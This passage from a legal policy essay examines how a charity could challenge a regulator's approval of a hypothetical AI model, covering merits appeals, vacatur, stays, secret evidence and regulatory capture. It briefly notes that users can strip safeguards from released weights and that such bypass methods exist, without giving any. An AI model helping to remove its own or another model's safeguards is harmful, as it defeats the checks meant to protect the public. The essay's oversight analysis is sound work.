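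### An appeal to a board that decides afresh

A court that finds an approval lawful and adequately explained must uphold it even if the judges suspect it is wrong. In an appeal on the merits, the appeal body decides the matter again and can replace the first decision with its own. Ireland allows such appeals for building projects. Someone who commented on a planning application can appeal to the national planning commission, which considers the application as if no one had decided it before. The permission does not take effect while the appeal is pending.

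A board for AI approvals might include a biologist and a machine-learning engineer. It could order a new test of the model with its safeguards removed, and then approve the model, refuse it or add conditions. A court could only send the decision back to the regulator, which might approve the model again with better reasons, as the SEC reimposed its terms after losing *Chenery*.

American judges have long disagreed about what to do with science they cannot follow. In the 1970s, Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit wanted courts to insist on thorough procedures and leave the science to agencies. His colleague Harold Leventhal thought judges should learn enough to check an agency's reasoning. The Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee*, which Elliott reads as a rebuke to him. In *State Farm*, the justices unanimously faulted NHTSA for never discussing an option,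 but split five to four over how to treat its evidence about belts. The votes suggest that Leventhal's approach works best when an agency has failed to consider something, so a court is well suited to hear a complaint that the regulator ignored a test. A specialist board is well suited to hear a complaint that a test the regulator relied on was weak.

A board's independence is less secure than a court's. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the ruling also puts the NRC, whose commissioners can overrule its licensing boards, under direct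 presidential control. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) discusses whether even specialist courts such as the Tax Court can remain independent.

A President who wanted Model M released might therefore be able to remove board members who opposed the release. The President can't remove federal judges, who normally serve for life. An AI statute should provide for review by both a board and a court. The board would decide the technical dispute first, and the court would then check the board's reasoning and its reading of the law.

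### Sending a decision back, with or without cancelling it

When a court finds a decision unlawful, it normally sends the decision back to the agency (remand) and usually also cancels it (vacatur). The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) contrasts vacatur with an injunction, which orders people to do something or to stop doing it. Vacatur removes only the decision's legal effect, so cancelling Model M's approval would make its release unlawful only if the law required an approval.

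Courts sometimes send a decision back but leave it in force while the agency corrects it. The D.C. Circuit began doing this in the 1970s, according to Slottje, and set out its test in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), a dispute over the fees the NRC charged a uranium processor. Judges consider how serious the error is, including how much doubt it raises about whether the agency made the right choice, and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (2020), a shipping company contested a benefit for a competitor's ships. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, called vacatur (cancelling the decision) "the normal remedy" and ordered it.

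People challenging nuclear licences have often had less success. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not properly explained why it rejected an objection about an emergency drill at the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire. But the court left the plant's licence in force to avoid what it called an "immensely disruptive interim status quo", according to an NRC paper on the ruling.

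The D.C. Circuit's *Oglala Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2018) concerned a uranium mine in South Dakota that the NRC had licensed in 2014. The NRC's own licensing board found that the staff had not properly studied the burial grounds and other sites that mattered to the Tribe. The NRC still kept the licence in force because the Tribe could not identify a site at risk of irreparable harm. The court called this a "Catch-22", since the Tribe needed the missing survey to find out which sites were at risk. But the court also left the licence in force. The company had said that its share price "would plummet" without the licence, and that a state rule prevented it from building for the time being. The Tribe lost the case in 2022.

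In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court also said that an inadequate environmental study does not always require a court to cancel the approval, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*. Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that the ruling could be read as an endorsement of leaving flawed approvals in place.

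The *Allied-Signal* test would favour the charity most before the developer releases Model M's weights. The error raises serious doubt about whether the model would have passed without its safeguards, and cancelling the approval at that stage would disrupt little beyond a launch. A year later, businesses would have built products on the weights, and cancellation would do almost nothing to reduce the danger. A court applying the same test could then leave the approval in force.

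The government has also questioned whether the APA lets courts cancel a decision for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the case, and the Justice Department has long argued for a similar limit on vacatur. Kavanaugh objected in 2024 that such a limit would leave people who want stricter regulation of others without a remedy, because the agency does not regulate them directly. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* reports that lower courts have continued to cancel rules for everyone. The charity's case illustrates Kavanaugh's point, since no order could protect only its members from an epidemic.

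### Asking for a stay

A stay suspends a decision while a court hears the challenge. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges weigh four factors: whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how much a stay would hurt others, and what the public interest requires. Courts can reach different results, as when the Fifth Circuit suspended the mifepristone rule and the Supreme Court restored it two weeks later.

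The charity has a good argument that it will win, but it would have trouble showing irreparable harm. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about naval sonar's effect on whales, the Supreme Court required challengers to show that such harm is likely. An epidemic is unlikely at the 1 in 1,000 chance invented for Model M. Like the Tribe, the charity also lacks the one study that could show how great the danger is.

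Another way to weigh the factors would favour the charity. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula for a similar kind of order. If *P* is the challenger's chance of winning, a judge should grant the order when

*P* × (harm to the challenger without it) > (1 − *P*) × (harm to the defendant from it).

Suppose the charity has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a win would keep the weights from being released. Suppose also that the release would cause 1,000 expected deaths, and that a year's delay would cost the developer $500 million. At $13 million per death, roughly the value the US Transportation Department has used, the deaths amount to $13 billion. Multiplied by the charity's 60 per cent chance of winning, that is $7.8 billion. The developer's loss, multiplied by the 40 per cent chance that the charity loses, is $0.2 billion. The charity should therefore get its stay unless its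 estimate of the risk is more than 39 times too high, which it could well be, since experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred. The calculation also includes deaths across the country, which a court would consider under the public interest, and leaves out what users would lose from the delay.

The charity could also argue that the irreparable harm is the loss of any useful remedy, which is certain once others copy the weights. Courts have accepted a version of this argument about secrets. In 1979 a federal appeals court suspended an order that the FBI give wiretap records to a Rhode Island newspaper, because the records could not be made confidential again once released. But the FBI was protecting its own records, whereas the charity would have to persuade a judge that copied weights threatened its members.

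### When a victory comes too late

The timeline below assumes that the judge refuses a stay and the case then moves fairly quickly. The insurers in *State Farm* won their first ruling less than a year after NHTSA dropped its requirement, but the Supreme Court didn't rule for another year. The ruling on the uranium mine came four years after the licence, and the ozone ruling came more than five years after the EPA set its limit.

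| Time after approval | In court | If Model M is only online | If the weights are downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | The charity has sued and asked for a stay. | The developer can switch the model off. | The developer releases the weights. |
| Day 45 | The judge refuses a stay. | A stay would have cut off access. | A stay would have stopped new downloads from the developer but left existing copies. |
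| Month 8 | The two sides finish their written arguments. | A newer model replaces Model M. | Users have made versions without safeguards. |
| Month 14 | The court cancels the approval. | Few people still use Model M. | No order can recall the copies. |
| Month 20 | The regulator decides again. | The decision mainly affects later models. | The decision mainly affects later models. |

In June 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the plant's owner vent radioactive gas from the damaged reactor building without holding the hearing that local people had requested. The owner had finished venting by the end of July. In November, the D.C. Circuit held in *Sholly v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC should have granted a hearing. Congress later allowed the NRC to put some licence changes into effect before a hearing.

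Even a late ruling against testing with the safeguards on would affect the regulator's next approval if it uses the same method for every model. The government might argue that the case is moot once Model M is obsolete, but courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and end too soon for a full hearing. The Supreme Court treated two years as short enough in *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016).

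### Keeping a remedy available

With an automatic pause, the charity would not have to prove irreparable harm in the first days. In the *Oglala Sioux* opinion, the D.C. Circuit contrasted the NRC's practice with that of an agency overseeing railway line closures. If anyone raised an environmental concern, that agency promised to suspend the closure until it had addressed the concern. Congress could likewise extend Model M's 14-day wait by 30 days whenever a challenger files a specific and supported objection to releasing the weights.

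Competitors would be tempted to misuse such a pause. Under a 1984 law, a drug company that sues a generic rival over a patent can usually block the FDA's final approval of the rival's product for up to 30 months. Some companies listed extra patents to get several pauses in a row, and in 2003 Congress generally limited them to one pause. An AI statute should allow one pause for each release, however many people object, and let the board end it early if the objection is weak.

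Staged release would keep a remedy available for longer. The regulator could approve online access first and consider releasing the weights only after several months of use, so that a court or board could hear a challenge while the developer can still switch the model off. In those months the regulator would also learn whether users could get around the safeguards, though not what the model could do once someone had removed them.

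A court or regulator can also attach conditions to an approval. The *Oglala Sioux* opinion describes an offshore wind farm case in which the D.C. Circuit let the developer keep its lease but required adequate seabed surveys before construction. It also cites an energy approval that was not to take effect until the agency had finished an environmental hearing. The regulator could approve Model M's weights but bar the developer from releasing them until the testers have repeated the biology test without safeguards. This would be more useful than a duty to report misuse afterwards, because the condition would apply while the developer still had the only copy.

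New evidence may appear after every deadline has passed, and the *Vermont Yankee* litigation shows how hard it can be to reopen an approval. A group opposing two reactors in Michigan asked the NRC's predecessor to reopen the case after the agency began to accept that saving energy might be an alternative to building a plant. The agency refused, partly because the group had offered no evidence on the subject at the original hearing, and the Supreme Court let the reactors' permit stand. An AI statute could require the regulator to reconsider within 30 days if someone submits test results that it did not have and that would probably have changed its decision. The regulator could then suspend access to an online model, but if the weights were already in circulation, it could only warn health authorities about what the model can do and refuse to approve the next model on the basis of the same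 test.

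## Challenging an approval that rests on secret evidence

The charity can't complain that the regulator ignored a classified memo if the charity doesn't know the memo exists. Besides the classified pass mark and test questions, Model M's file may contain intelligence reports and the developer's trade secrets. Courts and agencies have found several ways to let outsiders contest evidence without publishing it. All of them work better when officials withhold only material that would do real harm if disclosed.

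### Which secrets are worth keeping

Model M's answers may be the most dangerous part of the file. If the model gave correct advice on laboratory work with a pathogen, publishing that advice would give every reader the same help, and replacing the test would not remove the danger. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from a score of 40 out of 200.

Most test questions need to be kept from developers only while they are in use, but those that show which laboratory steps matter most should stay secret. Methods for bypassing the safeguards also need to be kept secret only for a limited time. While Model M is available only online, a working method is dangerous until the developer blocks it. Once anyone can download the weights, secrecy achieves little, because researchers have publicly described how to retrain such models to stop refusing requests.

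Disclosing an intelligence report could expose an informant or an intercepted conversation. Officials can often publish the report's conclusion, for example that a terrorist group has tried to use AI models, without revealing the source. Trade secrets, such as the developer's training methods, mainly need protection from competitors, so the charity's lawyer could safely read them after promising not to pass them on.

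None of these reasons would justify hiding how many testers the regulator used, whether they left the safeguards on or whether any of them objected. Publishing those facts might embarrass the regulator, but it would not help anyone make a pathogen. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily tell when officials have broken that rule.

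*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows how long a doubtful secrecy claim can stand. The widows of three civilians who died in a 1948 bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading the report. When the report became public about 50 years later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, because details of the aircraft itself might have been sensitive at the time.

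Overall test results can usually be published safely, and CAISI used to publish some. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office concerns reports that the centre had been told to stop. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the government's benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

### *Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

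A lawsuit now tests that distinction. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the text of the framework for reviewing AI models, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. The group also asked for the participants, terms and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws.

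The group asked for faster handling than usual. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer the request for faster handling within the 10 days the law allows, and the science office asked the group to send its request another way. On 1 September the group sued all four. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that it "does not seek classified information" and does not ask for the benchmark or threshold. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the June executive order classifies only the benchmarking. The group asked the court to order the release of the records by 30 September because new models were already going through the review.

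Without a lawsuit, the group might have waited much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request.

Meanwhile, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to publish the framework. Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The science office then released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions.

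On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the "trusted partners" allowed early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. It withheld every page and said it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy posted online.

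| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another law), 5 (internal advice and deliberation) |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners cleared for early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

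The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal followed an agreement with the plaintiff in September. No ruling on the exemptions is publicly known.

The government's case for withholding the framework itself looks weakest. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, and in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified. The government may have classified it since then. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official directs this for each document. A judge could ask who did so, when and why. For Exemption 3, the government relies on a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information companies share with it, but the government's own rules don't seem to fit that description.

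Exemption 5 protects advice given before a decision, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that it does not protect the policy an agency finally adopts. The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal trial judge rejected that claim for a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had circulated the directive widely as policy. Here, officials had shown a draft of the framework to the companies it would affect.

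The government has a better argument for withholding the draft order, which includes discussions with its lawyers. But it cited that draft as its record of the legal authority for the two programmes, so withholding it leaves the public without any official account of that authority. Exemption 4 may well protect the partners' names, since the government says it took them from developers' confidential customer lists. The dates of those messages show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

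Judges in FOIA cases decide afresh whether the government can withhold records, and may read the records in private, but they seldom overrule officials on national security. In 2012 a trial judge ordered the US Trade Representative to release a one-page paper on its negotiating position, after finding that it had not adequately explained why the paper was classified. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order the following year.

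Even if Protect Democracy wins, a judge in the Model M case can't use FOIA to show the charity's lawyer a test question that the public shouldn't see, because a record released to one requester is available to everyone.

### Protective orders in nuclear cases

In nuclear licensing, parties to a case can get restricted access to secret evidence. A protective order lets named people read a document if they promise to use it only in the case. To see details of a plant's security, they must also pass a background check and show that they need the document. For classified information, a party needs a cleared representative, meaning a lawyer or expert with a security clearance who can see evidence that the party may not.

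NRC hearing notices have usually let people request sensitive documents before they file a contention. They must apply within 10 days and persuade the staff that they will probably qualify as a party and have a real need for the documents. The charity could use a similar procedure to support an objection about material missing from the public file.

In 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled that San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group in California, could see relevant parts of the Diablo Canyon plant's security plan under a protective order. The group first had to find a qualified expert. The appeal board later heard the dispute in private.

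The agency that wants to keep a document secret often decides who needs to see it. In a 2004 dispute over plutonium fuel at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, a licensing board ruled that a citizens' group needed certain security documents, and the commissioners reversed the ruling. Cleared representatives also depend on the government for their clearances, which can take months to get. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms whose clients or work he objected to. Four of the firms sued and won in the trial courts, but a challenger with 14 days to act could not wait for such a ruling.

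### The closed hearing that Mothers for Peace did not get

Mothers for Peace returned to the NRC when Diablo Canyon's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied to store spent fuel at the site. The NRC refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review, partly because it thought a public process was unsuitable for sensitive security information. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the NRC's reasons and sent the matter back. The court held that secrecy could limit what the agency published but did not excuse it from considering the risk. Another appeals court disagreed in the Oyster Creek case in 2009, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) explains.

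The NRC staff then wrote a supplementary assessment, took public comments on a draft and concluded that an attack would not have a significant environmental impact. Mothers for Peace filed five proposed contentions. The group could not check the secret evidence behind the conclusion, so it asked for a closed hearing. In a brief, it argued that a closed hearing would protect the secrets and still let the group take part.

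The NRC refused, and the group lost in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). The court held that neither the environmental statute nor the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to share information in a closed hearing that FOIA allowed it to withhold. It also held that the refusal was not arbitrary (ELR, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2011). The NRC therefore had to consider the risk of an attack, but no outsider could test how well it had done so. An AI statute should give the charity's representatives an express right to a closed hearing, because a court may not infer one from a general right to take part.

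### Special advocates in Britain

In Britain, a lawyer with a security clearance can examine secret evidence for someone who may not see it. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hear evidence in a closed session if disclosing it would damage national security. The excluded party and its own lawyers leave, while the security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, stays to represent the party's interests. The government's chief law officers appoint the advocate, who can cross-examine witnesses and argue that the party should see more of the evidence.

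The advocate may talk freely with the party before reading the secret evidence but normally needs the court's permission to do so afterwards. In Model M's case, the advocate might find a memo about removing the safeguards and be unable to ask the charity's engineer whether the method it describes was sound. The advocate could take instructions on general points beforehand, but the engineer would have to guess what the memo might contain.

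If a court tells the government to disclose something and the government refuses, the Act lets the court stop it from relying on the related point or require it to make a concession.

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the Act's first five years in a 2022 report. He concluded that the closed procedure was needed and had generally worked fairly, but recommended practical improvements, including better support for special advocates. The advocates have been more critical, and have long complained that they can hardly ever call an independent expert. That would be a serious weakness in a dispute about biology.

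A closed hearing can also turn out to be pointless. In 2013, in a case under an earlier law, the UK Supreme Court heard secret evidence about the Treasury's restrictions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, after the government said the judges needed to see it. The judges found nothing in the closed judgment that affected their decision, and the bank won.

### Outside advisers to the US surveillance court

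The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance in the United States, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside advisers who are eligible to see classified information. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser helps the court rather than representing the person under surveillance, and has no right to appeal.

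This arrangement can miss factual errors. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, four times without appointing an outside adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. The cases did not appear to raise a new legal question, so nobody outside the government checked the facts. The flaw in Model M's test is also factual, so an adviser who appeared only in legally unusual cases would probably miss it.

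### Ralls and TikTok

American courts have sometimes required the government to disclose the unclassified part of its case. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama cited national security and ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the order took effect, but that Ralls had no right to the classified evidence.

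The company won because the order took away property protected by the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A developer might make the same argument if the government blocked its model. The approval of Model M takes no property from the charity, so the charity would need Congress to give it a similar right.

The TikTok case shows how a court can avoid relying on secret evidence. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. When TikTok sued, the government gave the D.C. Circuit classified evidence that the company and its lawyers could not see. TikTok objected and suggested appointing a neutral expert to examine it. The court upheld the law in December 2024 on the public evidence alone. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld the law without considering the classified material, a decision Justice Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion.

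The result suggests that the government may need secret evidence less often than it thinks. But TikTok was still at a disadvantage, because the courts gave weight to officials' public predictions about what China might do. The company could respond to those predictions but could not check the intelligence behind them. An AI regulator might likewise publish a confident summary of a secret test and ask judges to defer to it.

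### Does secrecy make a challenge impossible?

The case against challenging such an approval is that outsiders can't see the decisive facts about a dangerous model. A representative with security clearance who reads them may not be able to discuss them with anyone who understands them, and judges will usually defer to officials. Each extra reader also makes a leak more likely, and nobody can undo the leak of a method for making a pathogen.

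Most of the charity's complaint does not depend on secret evidence, though. The published statement of reasons already shows the mismatch between the regulator's question and its test, so a judge can see it without knowing the test questions. The judge can also interpret the legal standard for approval in public.

The secret pass mark is harder to deal with. The charity estimates that Model M would score about 100 without its safeguards, but can't tell whether that score would fail. With the board's permission, a cleared representative could tell the charity only whether its estimate exceeds the mark. The board should allow very few such answers, because together they could reveal the mark. If the mark could be any whole number from 0 to 200, someone who halved the remaining range with each question could find it in eight answers.

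The danger of leaks is also a weaker reason for secrecy when the challenge is to the release of a model's weights. If Model M's answers really are too dangerous for even a cleared biologist to read, as the regulator might say, the regulator has a strong reason not to let everyone download a model that can produce them. If the answers are useless, showing them to the biologist does little harm. This argument does not apply to intelligence sources or to test questions that themselves reveal something dangerous. It is also weaker for online access, where the developer can watch for misuse.

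Secrecy makes a challenge impossible when outsiders don't know that a record exists, or when no independent person is allowed to see it. The rules for Model M's file should prevent both.

### A layered file for Model M

The regulator could divide the file into three layers while writing it, to avoid sorting thousands of pages after a challenge arrives.

| Layer | Contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
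| Public summary | The statement of reasons, with scores, test conditions and any dissent; a list of every withheld record, giving its date, length and reason for secrecy | Everyone |
| Restricted file | The testers' working notes; the developer's confidential documents; details of safeguard failures that the developer has fixed | Lawyers and independent experts for the charity and other admitted parties, under a protective order |
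| Classified annex | The pass mark; the 60 classified questions; dangerous answers; safeguard failures not yet fixed; intelligence | The appeal board, the court and cleared representatives |

The charity would learn from the list of withheld records that a memo on "testing without safeguards" existed, even if the memo was in the annex. If the title was sensitive, the regulator could use a neutral description instead. The same rule would have exposed a gap in the Protect Democracy case, where the index lists no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. Protect Democracy can now ask whether the agencies failed to find such terms or never wrote them down.

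A reviewer outside the regulator should check what goes into the annex. There is some evidence that a second review leads to more disclosure. Since 1996, a panel of senior officials from several US agencies has heard appeals from people whose declassification requests have failed. By the mid-2010s it had released more information from most of the documents it had ruled on, though people often waited years for a decision.

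The reviewer for Model M would have to be much faster. It could start while the testers were still working and finish within five days of the statement of reasons. For each classified passage, the regulator would have to say who could use it to cause harm, whether a summary would avoid the harm, and when the secrecy should end. If the reviewer missed the deadline, trade secrets and working notes would move to the restricted file. Dangerous technical content and intelligence would stay in the annex until the reviewer decided, because nobody can take back a mistaken disclosure.

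Congress would also have to set a consequence for refusing access. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which applies to American criminal cases, offers a model. A judge can let prosecutors replace secret evidence with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. If no summary is adequate and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge. Under a similar rule for AI approvals, a regulator that refused to show its evidence even to a cleared representative could not use it to defend the approval.

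That rule would not help with evidence against the approval, because the regulator would not want to use that evidence anyway. If the annex held a memo about testing without safeguards, for example, excluding it would only hurt the charity. Cleared representatives should therefore see the whole annex, including evidence the regulator did not rely on.

The charity would need at least two representatives, a lawyer and either a biologist or a machine-learning engineer. Including a technical expert would avoid the British advocates' difficulty in finding one. Someone other than the regulator should appoint a pool of representatives in advance, so that they already have security clearances when the 14 days for filing an objection begin. They could read the annex on the regulator's premises and ask the board for permission to put a specific question to the charity. The board should answer within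 a day, because waiting a week would use up half the time for filing.

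## Regulatory capture and whether outside challenge reduces it

Even a cleared representative who read the whole file might not learn why the testers left Model M's safeguards on. The charity may suspect that the regulator wanted the model to pass. People often make such accusations but rarely prove them, partly because they use "capture" for almost any decision that pleases an industry.

### What counts as capture

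Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition. Regulation is captured when it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could disprove, and show that policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry sought this change and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it, not just that a firm gained from the decision.

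Well-known cases have failed this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast frequency band, and later writers blamed the influence of established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that historians found no evidence of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the refusal.

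The charity would have to rule out several innocent or merely different explanations.

| Explanation | Why the testers left the safeguards on | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | They assumed that few people could remove them. | Notes from before the test that state the assumption |
| Political pressure | Senior officials wanted the model out before a foreign rival's. | Instructions from those officials, with no sign that the developer had asked for them |
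| Shared expertise | The developer's engineers knew the model best and recommended the method in good faith. | The engineers' advice, including its limits |
| Capture | The developer knew that the model would do badly without safeguards and pressed for the easier test. | The developer's own test results and its messages to the regulator |

Even the evidence in the last row would prove only one instance, and the definition of capture requires a pattern. The charity would also need a measure of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed could serve as one. That would work if a licensing statute set a safety standard, but no such statute governs the American reviews of 2026, so their critics have to defend their own standard.

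Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may miss some real cases of capture. Officials who spend years among an industry's experts can come to share their outlook and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps everyone. Carpenter and Moss call this cultural capture. It can happen without anyone lobbying for a particular decision, so there may be no message for the charity to find.

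Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose that testing AI models brings benefits of $10 billion and costs $3 billion, and that the industry's influence destroys $4 billion of the benefits. The public is still $3 billion better off than with no testing. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the system. If the influence destroyed $8 billion, the public would be $1 billion worse off than with no testing. This would be strong capture, and it would be better to abolish the system or start again.

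### How influence reaches a regulator

Lobbying is the most visible route to regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 per cent of those in Washington. Much of this lobbying is legitimate, since regulators would write worse rules if they never heard from developers.

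Staff also move between regulators and firms. In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer, or may try to impress it by being rigorous. Banning AI regulators from hiring developers' staff would exclude many of the people who know how to test a model.

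A regulator also depends on firms for information. Testers may need the developer's computers, its engineers and a version of the model that the public cannot use. Anthropic's promise of computing power to the government, part of the settlement over Fable 5, could help officials test models but could also make them reluctant to offend a supplier. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in very complex industries even a well-meaning regulator may appear captured because it must rely on what firms know. The public may still be better off than if the regulator banned the activity or ignored it. Reiss (2012) similarly urges critics to find out when close relations serve the public instead of calling all of them capture.

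Fees also make regulators dependent on industry. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies' fees pay for most of the FDA's work on human drugs. A drug company pays its application fee whatever the FDA decides, so the fee does not directly reward approval. But the fee programme lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate the agency's performance goals, the main ones being deadlines.

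### Drugs approved just before a deadline

When Congress introduced the fees in 1992, the FDA agreed to review most priority drugs within six months and most others within twelve, later cut to ten. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

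| What happened to the drug later | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of it | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the study is better evidence that a link exists than of its size.

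FDA staff disputed the findings in the same journal, saying that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. The researchers corrected the data but stood by their main finding. A larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Nicholas Downing's team (2017) examined 222 drugs and biological treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 later had a serious safety event such as a new boxed warning. Products approved close to a deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of the others.

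The link may not be entirely causal. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they may be more likely to reach the deadline, and they may also involve riskier drugs. Even a causal link would not prove capture, because patients had also campaigned for faster decisions, and officials can rush to meet a target without any company asking them to. Still, the studies suggest that approvals made under time pressure, like Model M's, are worth re-examining.

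### Ayres and Braithwaite's case for a third party

Someone outside the regulator could take that second look. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) argue that regulation often works best when officials and firms trust each other, and officials overlook small faults as long as the firm makes an honest effort. They add that the long, friendly relationships behind this trust also make capture easier. A government can rotate its staff or limit their discretion to prevent capture, but this makes trust harder to build.

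They propose adding a public-interest group as a third player. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. In their game-theoretic model, a firm behaves well partly because it expects the regulator to punish cheating. A captured regulator no longer wants to punish, so the firm can cheat safely. If the group can punish the firm instead, the firm gains less from capturing the regulator.

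A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how much less. Suppose that an undeserved approval is worth *G* = $100 million to a developer and that influencing the regulator costs *c* = $20 million. If *q* is the chance that a group challenges the approval and has it cancelled in time, the developer's expected profit from capture is

*G* × (1 − *q*) − *c*.

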